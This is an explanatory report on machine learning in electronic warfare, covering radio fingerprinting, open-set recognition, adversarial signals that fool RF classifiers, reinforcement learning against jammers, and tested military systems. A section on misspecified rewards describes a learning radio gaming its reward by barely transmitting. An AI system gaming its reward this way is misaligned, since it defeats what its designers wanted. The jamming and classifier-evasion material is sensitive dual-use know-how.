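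ORACLE, a public dataset described in *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026), uses 16 radios of one model that all send the same data with the same address, so that only the hardware differs. Radios with similar hardware are harder to tell apart, and *CSI-RFF* (2026) found that Wi-Fi cards from one manufacturer had more similar fingerprints than cards from different brands.

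The main difficulty is that the receiver never gets the fingerprint by itself. What it records is:

*recording = receiver's distortions of (the path's distortions of (the transmitter's signal)) + noise*

A network trained to identify radios from recordings made in one room may also learn that room's echoes. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 85% to 9% when the training and test recordings came from different environments. In another, a small change in the receiver reduced accuracy by about 20%. The paper's own method removes path effects from the signal and uses a second network to correct for a new receiver. It identified the transmitter correctly more than 90% of the time, but only in simulation, with 12 transmitters and a signal about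 250 times as strong as the noise.

Tests on real recordings are somewhat encouraging. WiSig, a public dataset, contains signals from 174 Wi-Fi transmitters, captured by 41 receivers on four days over a month. *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) reports accuracies between 88% and 94% after training on three of the days and testing on the fourth. The variety of receivers in the training data seems to have helped more than the choice of network. However, the test used only six transmitters, and the same 12 receivers for training and testing. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) reports 91.2% accuracy in its hardest case, with changing reflections and no clear line of sight. There, networks that used raw I/Q samples always did worse than those that used spectrograms, which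 are images of how a signal's frequencies change over time.

All these tests also began with labelled recordings of every transmitter. A company can make such recordings of its own equipment, but an air force can't arrange to record an opponent's radars one at a time.

### Combining sources

Several receivers can make up for one another's weaknesses. They can share their decisions, which *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) calls hard combining, or their measurements, which it calls soft combining. Sharing measurements preserves more information but uses more of the radio link's capacity.

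Suppose five radios check whether a frequency is in use, and each detects a signal 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If they decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, the group detects the signal 94% of the time and gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time. But their errors may not be independent, because a hill that hides the transmitter from one radio may hide it from all five.

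Combining reports gives an opponent another way to mislead the group. *SNR-Adaptive Optimal Threshold Design for Energy Detection in Dynamic Spectrum Access* (2026) warns that unreliable or malicious members of a network can submit false reports. If two of the five radios always report that the frequency is free, the other three must all detect the signal to form a majority, and the group's detection rate drops to 51%. If the two always report that it is busy, one mistake by any of the other three causes a false alarm, which happens 27% of the time.

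A single radar can also combine different representations of one signal. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) designed a radar that recognises three types of jamming by combining two kinds of spectrogram with the signal's shape over time. It then adds measurements from a passive radar, which listens without transmitting, before choosing a protective waveform. Its recognition accuracy was 1.4 to 14.5 percentage points higher than that of three simpler classifiers.

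### Recognising that a signal is new

The classifiers described so far assign every signal to a type on a fixed list, even when its true type is not listed. Softmax can then give the wrong answer a high probability. Suppose a classifier trained on types A, B and C gives a new signal scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives A 94%, B 5% and C 2% after rounding. The 94% means only that the signal resembles A far more than it resembles B or C, and the signal could still be quite unlike A.

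*Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) points out that a classifier built this way will identify a rogue device as whichever authorised device it most resembles. A security system that relies on it would therefore let intruders in. In electronic warfare, the same fault could cause a system to mistake a new radar for a known one and select the response planned for the known one.

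Open-set recognition is the attempt to avoid this. The classifier has to label signals of known types correctly and label all others "unknown". Researchers have tried several ways to do it:

- **A threshold on the softmax output.** The system rejects a signal if no type gets a high enough share. This is simple, but it would miss the new signal in the example.
- **An extra output.** A method called OpenMax adds "unknown" to the list of possible answers.
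- **A model of what familiar signals look like.** Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026), in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, propose recording where known signals fall among the network's internal numbers and rejecting any signal that falls far from all of them.

Each method needs a cut-off, which again means trading misses against false alarms. A strict cut-off makes the system reject distorted signals from familiar radars, while a lenient one makes it mistake new radars for known ones. Engineers can tune the cut-off only on "unknown" signals they already have, which don't include the opponent's next waveform. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) treats detecting unknown transmitters as a separate task from identifying known ones, partly because there may be no labelled examples to learn from.

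A signal flagged as unknown isn't necessarily hostile. It could come from a new radar or a faulty taxi radio. If exceptions are as common as Haigh argues, an operator may get many such flags.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector of hostile signals can produce mostly false alarms if hostile signals are rare. Suppose a receiver picks up 10,000 emissions, of which 10 are hostile. If the detector catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms and only 9 or 10 correct detections.

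| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

On average, 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms are real, or about 9%. Catching every hostile signal would barely change this, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half the alarms real. A second check with the same error rates would raise the proportion to about 90% if its errors were independent of the first. Running the same classifier again on the same radar probably wouldn't provide that independence, since it would tend to repeat its mistake.

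The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common hostile signals are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 emissions were hostile, the same detector would be right in 91% of its alarms. Standard datasets don't show this effect because they usually contain equal numbers of each signal type. For example, RadioML 2016.10a has 1,000 examples of every modulation at every SNR. A buyer therefore needs to know a detector's false-alarm rate and how common hostile signals are likely to be where it will operate.

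### Signals altered to mislead a classifier

The error rates in that example apply only if nobody is trying to cause errors. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) showed that small, calculated changes to a signal could make a neural network misclassify its modulation. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and had already found the same weakness in networks that classify images.

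The changes did far more damage than random noise of the same power. In the most favourable case, an attacker who knew both the network and the exact signal could make every answer wrong with a change about as strong as the background noise. Changes designed without access to the network also worked but needed more power.

These results came from a computer simulation that added the change directly to the receiver's samples. Over the air, the change would come from another transmitter, and reflections and hardware would distort it. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) studied the effect of that path. Sadeghi and Larsson found that their changes still worked when they were out of step with the signal, so an attacker would not need to synchronize the two, but the distortion would remain a problem.

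Work on defences began soon afterwards. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019) covers how to detect altered signals and how well the attack works under physical conditions. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) proposes training the network to reconstruct its input before training it to classify signals. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) also addresses defences. Defences face the same difficulty over the air as attacks. If a defence looks for small irregularities in the samples, an unfamiliar receiver or new reflections may also produce irregularities.

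The simulations show that the weakness exists, but not how often an opponent could exploit it in the field. An opponent may not need such a refined attack, since a modest tuning error alone reduced the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' classifier by more than 20 percentage points. Altering signals to mislead a classifier also affects only how it classifies those signals, whereas corrupting what a system learns during use could affect its later decisions too.

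### Why intent is harder to infer than identity

Working out what a known transmitter is doing can be difficult even before the question of intent arises. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa trained networks to identify seven types of drone from their radio signals, and to tell whether each drone was hovering or flying. Their baseline network identified every type at least 84% of the time. But when the DJI Air 2S was flying, the network recognised this only 41.5% of the time and reported hovering 50.9% of the time. A network that determined the type first and then the activity recognised the Air 2S's flight 86.2% of the time. Even perfect recognition of activity would not reveal a drone's purpose, since a drone may hover to film an event or to direct artillery.

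A researcher can check a claim about identity by looking at which radio was switched on, but recordings of signals rarely come with a record of what the operator intended. Without reliable labels for intent, engineers have little to train a model on and no clear way to measure its accuracy. Haigh gives no error rates for inferring intent, and published tests seem to be scarce.

Intent is also easier to disguise than identity. He and colleagues note that a transmitter's hardware imperfections are hard to imitate, but an operator who wants to appear threatening or harmless may need only to change the radar's mode or switch it off. The operator can also change their mind, and the signal may not show this until they next act.

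Finally, the same signal can support different conclusions depending on facts that the receiver can't measure. Suppose a radar switches from searching the sky to tracking one aircraft before 90% of attacks, and also during 30% of routine encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 leads to an attack, seeing the switch raises the chance of an attack to only 0.3%. If one encounter in five leads to an attack, as might happen in a crisis, the same switch raises the chance to 43%. The estimate of how many encounters lead to an attack has to come from people's judgement of the political and military situation.

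## Choosing a response and learning from its effect

A system that has judged what is transmitting still has to choose what to do about it, usually before the judgement is certain. In an invented example, a radio can send each message on one of three channels. A jammer that covers one channel at a time sweeps through them in order: 1, 2, 3 and back to 1. Engineers describe the radio's decision problem in five parts:

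- **State:** what the radio knows when it chooses, which is the channel the jammer covered last.
- **Available settings:** the three channels.
- **Reward:** +1 if the message gets through and −1 if the jammer blocks it.
- **Uncertainty:** the receiver may misjudge where the jammer was, and the jammer may change its order.
- **Deadline:** the radio has to choose before the next message is due.

Real equipment has many more settings. Haigh counts more than 1,000 adjustable parameters in a single radio transceiver and expects decisions within milliseconds or less. Even ten settings with four values each give just over a million combinations. Trying each one for a millisecond would take more than 17 minutes, so the software has to estimate how well most combinations would work without trying them.

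Haigh and Andrusenko argue that electronic protection and electronic attack are the same problem for the software, differing only in whether the objective concerns the user's equipment or the opponent's.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest method is a lookup table. A designer who knows the sweep might write: if the jammer was on channel 1, use 3; if on 2, use 1; if on 3, use 2. The table takes almost no time to run and is easy to check. But if the jammer reverses its order, it blocks every message, because the table now sends the radio to the jammer's next channel.

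Optimisation over a model uses predicted rewards, instead of a table, to choose a response. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that the jammer moves up one channel and a 20% chance that it moves down one. If the jammer was last on channel 1, the expected reward is −0.6 on channel 2 and +0.6 on channel 3. On channel 1 it is +1, because the jammer always changes channel. The calculation therefore selects channel 1, a better choice than the one in the designer's table. The quality of the choice depends on the model's accuracy, however, and the model stays the same unless something updates it.

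A bandit algorithm learns the value of single choices from the rewards they bring. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which a gambler has to play to find out which pays best. An algorithm that ignores the state has no basis for preferring one channel, because each delivers two messages in three. If it keeps separate values for each state, it can learn to avoid the sweep.

A bandit also has to decide how often to try choices that look worse. One common rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for choices it has rarely tried:

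*score = average reward + √(ln(total tries) / tries of this choice)*

After 100 tries in total, a channel with an average reward of 0.6 from 90 tries scores 0.83, and one with an average of 0.5 from 10 tries scores 1.18. The radio therefore tries the second channel again, in case its low average was bad luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks* (Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda, 2025) uses a variant that also tracks how much jamming each choice has encountered.

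Full reinforcement learning accounts for the later effects of a choice. Suppose a radio at full power delivers 3 units of data in a clear slot but alerts a jammer, which then blocks the whole next slot. At low power, the radio delivers 2 units per slot without alerting the jammer. A bandit algorithm that compares rewards only in clear slots chooses full power. But low power delivers more data over time, because full power loses every second slot and averages only 1.5 units per slot.

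Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, handles this by adding the value of the next state to each reward:

*new value = old value + step size × (reward + discount × best value in the next state − old value)*

The step size sets how much each result changes the value. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With a discount of 0.9, low power is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 in the long run and full power about 15.8, so the radio learns to keep its power down. When there are too many states for a table of values, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) can estimate the values instead.

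*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) argues that most earlier studies called their method reinforcement learning but modelled a jammer that did not respond to the radio's actions, which reduces the task to a bandit problem. A radio trained this way fails against a jammer that adapts to it, because its training did not account for what its transmissions reveal to the jammer.

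### The three-channel radio, step by step

Suppose the three-channel radio has no table and no model. It keeps a value for each channel in each state, starts them all at 0, and moves a value halfway towards each reward. This is Q-learning with a step size of one half and a discount of 0, since the sweep does not depend on what the radio does. For the state in which the jammer was last on channel 1, the values might change like this:

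| What happens | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio tries 2; the jammer blocks it | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Radio tries 3; the message gets through | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Radio tries 3; the message gets through | 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Jammer reverses its order; radio tries 3 and fails | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The failure lowers channel 3's value from 0.75 to 0.75 + ½ × (−1 − 0.75) = −0.125. Channel 1, which the radio has never tried in this state, now has the highest value, 0, and happens to be safe because the jammer has just left it. Channel 2 has also been clear since the reversal, but its value is still the −0.5 learned under the old order. Like Mitola's radio near the stadium, this one has to retry a choice it has rated poorly to find out that it has improved, so many learners occasionally choose at random.

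The halfway step makes the radio switch quickly. One failure pushes any value below 0, however many successes came before it, so a passing lorry that blocks one message could make the radio leave a good channel. With a step of one tenth, a value close to 1 takes seven failures to fall below 0. The radio then stays on the channel after one blocked message, but it loses more messages when the jammer changes its behaviour. The best step size depends on how often the jammer does this, which the designer usually doesn't know.

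### What simulated radios and radars have learned

Sagduyu and colleagues tested a radio in simulation against a jammer that listened for transmissions and jammed any signal stronger than a threshold. The jammer lowered the threshold after each time slot in which it did not jam and raised it after each slot in which it did. The radio chose from 101 power levels, knowing only whether the jammer had hit its last transmission. Every 5,000 episodes of 200 slots each, the simulation changed how strongly the jammer received the radio's signal.

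Over 20,000 episodes, the learning radio averaged about 1.8 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, against 0.02 for a radio fixed at full power, by keeping the signal reaching the jammer below the detection threshold. The gap is so large mainly because the jammer detects the full-power radio in every slot. By the paper's formulas, a radio fixed at 19% of full power would never have triggered the jammer and would have averaged about 1.5. However, its designers would have needed to know the threshold to choose that level, whereas the learning radio found a suitable level by itself.

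When the radio could also change its modulation, it scored about three times as much as the fixed radio. The ratio fell partly because this test used a throughput measure that scored jammed links higher. With two channels, the learning radio scored about twice as much as one that switched channels periodically. A DQN that observed only the total received power, not whether jamming had occurred, did about 3% worse than the table on one channel and about 10% worse on two.

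The radio needed a lot of training. It started by choosing entirely at random and cut the share of random choices by 0.1% after each episode, so it took about 4,600 episodes, or 920,000 slots, to reach the minimum of 1%. It recovered much faster after later changes, within what the paper calls a small number of episodes.

*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio facing three jammers. One attacks when it detects a strong enough signal, and the other two sweep across the band in repeating patterns. The radio can change power and modulation every millisecond, but it can change frequency only every three milliseconds because both ends of the link have to switch together. Separate neural networks choose the frequency, power and modulation.

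Letting each network decide at its own pace raised throughput by 93.12% over a version that made every choice at three-millisecond intervals. Both versions learned, so the gain came from faster decisions. Always transmitting at full power did worse than adapting the power, again because it exposed the radio to the jammer that listens.

The same team tested how errors in measuring the jamming affect the radio's choices. When the errors were twice as large as the designers had allowed for, a network trained on perfect measurements made the same choice it would have made without errors only 42.2% of the time. One remedy was to train the network to keep the estimated value of its best choice above those of the others for any error within the expected range. Within that range, a network trained this way made the same choice around 83.3% of the time, but the training reduced throughput by 2.38%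 when measurements were perfect.

A radar can gain much more by modelling its opponent, according to Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*. Their radar splits each pulse into four parts and sends each part on one of three frequencies, which gives 3⁴ = 81 patterns. The jammer tries to match the frequencies. The team compared four ways of learning which pattern to send:

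- **Exp3,** a bandit, learns only from the score of the pattern it sent. To compensate for rarely trying some patterns, it gives more weight to each result from them.
- **A DQN** learns from the same kind of score.
- **Action modelling** uses the frequencies on which the radar observed jamming to calculate what all 81 patterns would have scored, so every pulse teaches it about every pattern.
- **Opponent modelling** also counts what the jammer did after each recent sequence of pulses. If it chose frequency 1 after a certain sequence in seven cases out of ten, the radar predicts a 70% chance that it will do so again.

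The team measured how many pulses each method needed before the radar's signal was consistently twice as strong as the jamming and noise combined. The radar sends 1,000 pulses a second:

| Jammer's behaviour | Exp3 | DQN | Action modelling | Opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random mix on every pulse | 9,000 (9 s) | 40,000 (40 s) | 1,500 (1.5 s) | 8 (0.008 s) |
| Fixed rule based on the last two pulses | Not reached | 200,000 (3 min 20 s) | Not reached | 1,200 (1.2 s) |
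| Rule based on the last two pulses, with some randomness | Not reached | 1.2 million (20 min) | Not reached | 2,200 (2.2 s) |

These are averages over 1,000 simulated trials. The conditions suited opponent modelling well: the jammer never changed its rule, the designers programmed the radar with the number of past pulses the rule used, and the radar could detect which frequencies the jammer had chosen. A jammer that was itself learning would change its rule, and the radar's counts would then be out of date.

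Other recent studies used opponents that don't react to the learner's choices, which makes them easier in that respect. Abdolkhani and colleagues' radio faced a jammer that alternated at random between attacking and resting. Wang and colleagues used a jammer that switched between three types of jamming in order, back and forth, or at random. Their DQN learned faster and more steadily than SARSA, an older form of reinforcement learning, but that comparison doesn't show how well it would perform relative to a simple rule or a bandit.

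The studies by Sagduyu, Zhao, Liu and Abdolkhani and their colleagues were all done in simulation, but some related work in 2026 used real radios. In *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026), a small wheeled robot monitored its Wi-Fi channel for interference, which a software-defined radio transmitted in five-second bursts, and the researchers compared three arrangements for switching links. A fixed rule can do that kind of switching, so the test provides little evidence about learned choices. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) describes a bench test with three software-defined radios. The machine learning was on the adversary's side, and the researchers used it to check whether an adversary could detect their countermeasures.

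### Whether there is time to learn during a mission

Liu and colleagues' DQN needed 20 minutes against the hardest jammer, in which time an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 300 km. Haigh and Andrusenko had already called the usual form of reinforcement learning "generally inappropriate for in-mission EW" in 2021, because it needs too much computation and too many examples. They define reinforcement learning as the problem of improving through direct interaction with the surroundings, and argue that small models solve it better.

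Among small models, Haigh and Andrusenko prefer the support vector machine, which predicts by comparing a new case with a limited number of stored examples. Suppose a radio has found that slowing its data rate delivered 90% of messages under narrow noise and 30% under wide noise. It now meets noise with a similarity of 0.8 to the narrow case and 0.2 to the wide one. A simple weighted average predicts 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. A support vector machine also relies on similarity to a few examples but calculates its weights differently. According to Haigh and Andrusenko, it can learn from a single example and run in under a millisecond on ordinary processors.

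Their main example is the Strategy Optimizer, which the US research company BBN built to protect radio networks from jamming and interference. It has two parts:

- **The Rapid Response Engine** takes a description of the current conditions, predicts how well each available strategy would perform and selects the best. It also decides when to retrain.
- **The Long-Term Response Engine** uses reports of how strategies actually performed to retrain the support vector machines behind those predictions.

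Because of this division, the radio can respond before training finishes. Haigh and Andrusenko call the Strategy Optimizer the first known system of its kind to learn during a mission fast enough to be useful, and report that it performs well even without initial training data. These claims come from people close to the system (Haigh used to work at BBN), and their 2021 article gives no performance figures.

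A model can learn a lot from one observation if it already contains some physics. For example, a radio that models how power falls with distance can use one measurement at 5 km to predict the power at 10 km. Haigh argues that models which combine such knowledge with data do better than purely data-driven ones when examples are scarce or conditions change. But knowing the physics doesn't reveal what an opponent intends to do next, and one observation of a jammer's behaviour may be a fluke.

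Haigh also suggests freezing a large neural network and retraining only its last layer during the mission, as described earlier. If that layer connects 128 inputs to 10 outputs, retraining adjusts 1,290 numbers instead of perhaps millions. However, the last layer can only use what the frozen layers pass on, so if a new jammer differs from known ones in a feature that those layers discard, retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

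Researchers who favour deep learning answer that most of the learning can happen before the mission. Cai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to choose where to place radars when jammers are present. Its placements covered about as much of the area as those found by evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidate answers over many rounds, and it chose them about 7,000 times faster. That speed is for a network that has already been trained, so it doesn't show that a network can learn quickly from a situation it has never encountered.

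Meta-learning addresses this more directly by training a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. In MAML, the best-known method, an inner loop adapts the model to one task, and an outer loop adjusts the model's starting parameters so that the inner loop does better across all the tasks. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) proposes training across many attack scenarios in this way, so that the system learns how to adapt instead of a fixed response.

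In an invented example, a model has one adjustable number, and its best value is 2 against one kind of jammer and 10 against another. A model that starts at 6 and moves halfway towards the best value with each example is within 1 of either value after two examples. A model that starts at 0 is still 2.5 away from 10. The advantage disappears if the new jammer is unlike any in training. If the best value is 50, the model that started at 6 is still 11 away after two examples.

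Meta-learning has shown encouraging results on related problems. *Resilient UAV Trajectory Planning via Few-Shot Meta-Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies MAML to planning drone flights, learning starting values across tasks and then adapting them from a few samples. In *Active Sensing with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Emitter Localization from RF Observations* (2026), meta-learning helped a system locate transmitters in surroundings it had not been trained on. Neither task includes a jammer that responds to what the system does. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) notes that the full version of MAML requires a lot of computation, and describes approximations that require less.

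Liu and colleagues' results support Haigh and Andrusenko's objection to learning from scratch during a mission. They are less informative about pre-trained networks, because the DQN started with no experience. Zhao and colleagues' radio trained for 2,000 episodes of 30 milliseconds, only a minute of simulated transmission, so the number of examples needed also varies greatly with the problem. None of these studies tests a pre-trained network and a small model such as the Strategy Optimizer's against the same unfamiliar jammer, which would help most to settle the disagreement.

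Even a fast, small model can make the full-power mistake if it picks whichever strategy it predicts will perform best right now, gaining in this slot and losing more in the next. To avoid this, it must predict how the opponent will react. Liu and colleagues' opponent model learned to do so from a couple of thousand pulses, but only because the jammer followed a fixed rule.

### When nobody can see the effect

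All these methods depend on measuring a reward. Even a radio that gets reports from the receiver can be misled. If no report comes, the jammer may have blocked either the message or the report. If it blocked only the report, the radio lowers the value it assigns to a choice that worked.

It is harder to tell whether a radio has hidden from a jammer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radio lowers its power and the next slot is clear. The jammer may have missed the signal, or it may have been idle, as it is half the time. If the radio's software starts with a 50% probability that low power hides it, one clear slot raises that to 67%, and three raise it to 89%. This assumes that the jammer's chance of being idle in each slot doesn't depend on what it did in earlier slots. If it stays idle for long stretches, as Abdolkhani and colleagues' jammer can, three clear slots in a row are little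 better evidence than one.

A jammer's software has even less evidence to work with, because it can only infer the jamming's effect from what the opponent does next. A radar operator who realises what is happening can keep behaving as though the jamming had worked. The software would then learn to repeat a technique that has no effect, and people reviewing its record would see a series of apparent successes.

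Deception creates a similar problem for a radar protecting itself. If the radar is rewarded for a strong, clear echo, a convincing false target can produce as high a reward as a real one. The radar can reduce the reward for a false target only if it first recognises the target as false. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes "metacognitive" radar, which balances trying new strategies against improving existing ones, and notes that researchers had not yet explored its use against deception.

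A reward can also penalize the wrong part of a system. In Zhao and colleagues' radio, the modulation and power networks at first shared a reward. When the power network chose badly, throughput fell and the modulation network also received a low reward, even if its own choice was the best available, so it learned slowly. The team then gave the modulation network a separate reward based on whether its choice suited the signal strength at that moment, and the radio learned faster and reached a better result.

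### Rewards that teach the wrong behaviour

A system can measure its reward perfectly and still learn behavior nobody wanted, because the designer rewarded the wrong thing. Suppose a designer wants a reliable radio and rewards it for the share of its messages that arrive. The radio scores 90% if it sends 1,000 messages and 900 arrive, but 100% if it waits for ideal conditions and sends only 10, all of which arrive, so it learns to send 10. If the designer rewards it for avoiding jamming instead, its best strategy is never to transmit.

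Sagduyu and colleagues avoided that problem by rewarding the amount of data the link could carry, which is zero when the radio is silent. Like any single measure, this reward leaves things out. It counts every bit equally, so it does not favor sending an urgent warning before routine traffic. It also does not account for interference with other users. Abdolkhani and colleagues dealt with interference separately, by capping how much of the radio's power could reach the channel's licensed user.

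The size of a reward matters as well as what it measures. For one type of jamming, Wang and colleagues give their radar a reward of +30 when the jamming misses its signal and −100 when the jamming covers it completely. When the two partly overlap, the reward is the ratio of the signal to the jamming plus noise.

Suppose one waveform escapes jamming completely 80% of the time and is completely jammed the other 20%. Its average reward is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. Another waveform is always partially jammed and earns 5 every time. The radar learns to prefer the second, and would switch to the first only if it escaped more than about 81% of the time. This preference may suit a radar that must never lose sight of an incoming missile, but not one that needs an occasional clear look at a distant aircraft. Both radars would learn it from the same rewards of 30 and −100, which the operator may not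 know.

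## What has been tested and what has been fielded

The learning radios and radars in the previous section worked mostly in simulation. Companies and armed forces have also tested related equipment in laboratories and in flight. These systems differ in how much they do without a person. Some only help analysts between missions, while others identify emitters on board, pick a stored response, or create a new one for an unfamiliar signal.

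The evidence also varies in strength. A laboratory test uses real hardware but leaves out real terrain and radio traffic. A flight over a test range includes both, but usually not an opponent who is trying to make the system fail. Often the only public account of a test comes from the company that built the equipment.

| System | What it does, or is meant to do | Strongest public evidence | Who reports it |
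|---|---|---|---|
| Project DEEP THOUGHT (Royal Air Force) | Helps people interpret electronic warfare data | Statement that tools are in development and testing | A UK minister |
| Project Overwatch (F-35 fighter) | Identifies emitters for the pilot | Flight test | The maker |
| Conventional aircraft equipment | Matches a radar to a stored response | In service | Armed forces |
| Next Generation Jammer (US Navy) | Allegedly jams without human permission | Press claim | The press |
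| BLADE (US research programme) | Creates responses to unfamiliar radio links | Flight tests | The maker |
| ARC (US research programme) | Creates responses to unfamiliar radars | Laboratory test | A contractor |
| Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (US contest) | Shares frequencies among radio networks | Contest on laboratory hardware | The organiser |
| Smart Communication Jammer System (India) | Detects and jams cognitive radios | Stated requirements only | The developer and the press |

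### Helping analysts between missions

The Royal Air Force's Project DEEP THOUGHT applies machine learning to data about enemy radio and radar emissions. The spread of drones has sharply increased the amount of such data. According to UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*, which relays a UK Defence Journal report, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, said in a parliamentary answer that the Ministry of Defence was developing and testing decision-support tools for operational commanders, partly to analyse information at machine speed. In the answer as reported, he does not mention software that controls a jammer.

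Little else is public. *UK military AI programmes*, a list compiled by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says the ministry named DEEP THOUGHT only after refusing a freedom-of-information request. The group's *Killing By Code* says the ministry has refused to give details to the group or to national media, so outsiders can't tell whether the software makes analysts faster or more accurate. Osborne, in *Debrief*, reports that the Royal Air Force is experimenting with data science to sift the growing volume of electronic data from its aircraft, which may be the same work.

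AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications, quotes a representative of the British company Faculty on trials with US Special Operations Command. Faculty's team collected signals from different emitters in a crowded area. On the first day, its software identified some of them but missed others, and the team noticed odd signals it had not been tracking. Staff worked on the data overnight. The representative said a team can retrain this type of model if it has labelled the data properly.

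This trial used real signals, although the account comes from the company. People noticed the problem and prepared the retraining data, so the trial resembles a faster version of the threat library cycle. It also required engineers nearby and a night for them to work.

### Identifying emitters on board

Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch put a trained AI model aboard an F-35. In February, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that the aircraft had flown from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and that the model had resolved ambiguities about which emitters the aircraft was detecting. The company claims this was the first time an AI model of this kind had produced its own identification on a pilot's display in flight.

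According to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026), the model was small enough to run on the aircraft's own computers. Lockheed Martin paid for the work from its research budget rather than under a specific Air Force contract. Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* also describes a company-led demonstration, in which the aircraft's software received a confusing set of inputs.

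After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Because the retraining happened on the ground, Overwatch is closer to an aircraft that receives a new library between flights than to one that learns during a mission. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, notes that the total time is unknown because the published figure excludes the time taken to get the data to the engineers and send the update back. He describes a system that updates itself in combat as a "holy grail" that remains theoretical.

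An earlier case shows what such a model might improve. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a US F-35 patrolling NATO's eastern flank failed to identify an SA-20, a Russian-made air-defence system that intelligence had already located. Colonel Craig Andrle, who led the fighter wing involved, thought the SA-20 might have been using a war reserve mode, a setting that forces avoid in peacetime so that nobody can record it. Trevithick recounts that the F-35 flagged the signal, and personnel then updated the data and reloaded it into the jet.

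That was an operational success for the existing method. A retrained classifier might have shortened the last part of the process, but somebody would still have needed to know that the unfamiliar signal came from an SA-20 to label it. Intelligence supplied that knowledge in this case. Identifying a radar that nobody had located or seen could take weeks, even if retraining the classifier then took only minutes.

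During the Overwatch flight, the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the new model, so the model's answers did not replace the existing system's without the pilot knowing. Lockheed Martin hasn't published how often the two disagreed or which was right when they did, which makes the comparison less informative. It also hasn't given an error rate or the number of emitters in the test.

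The number of emitters matters because a short run of correct answers is weak evidence. A model that is wrong 26% of the time would still identify ten emitters out of ten about once in 20 attempts, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. It would take about 300 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, assuming that each answer was an independent test. Lockheed Martin plans to keep training its model to make it more reliable and accurate, and says the results will inform "potential integration pathways", which describes a demonstration rather than equipment that squadrons already use.

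### Choosing a stored response

According to DARPA's summary of its ARC programme, conventional aircraft equipment identifies a radar and then selects a preprogrammed response. It can do this automatically, without learning. Some newer products leave the choice to a person. BAE Systems' *AI-enabled Electromagnetic Warfare* (2026) describes a counter-drone system, still being built, that would identify enemy drones and give a user options for neutralising them.

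In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a press report claimed that the US Navy's Next Generation Jammer was acting against Iranian radars without human permission. The EA-18G Growler, which has a crew of two, carries the jammer in pods. Neither the Navy nor the Pentagon's operational test office appears to have published anything that supports the claim, so it remains unconfirmed.

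The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying in a March 11 video briefing that AI tools help "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders can make faster decisions. He was describing AI that analyzes data for people, and his statement neither confirms nor rules out autonomous jamming.

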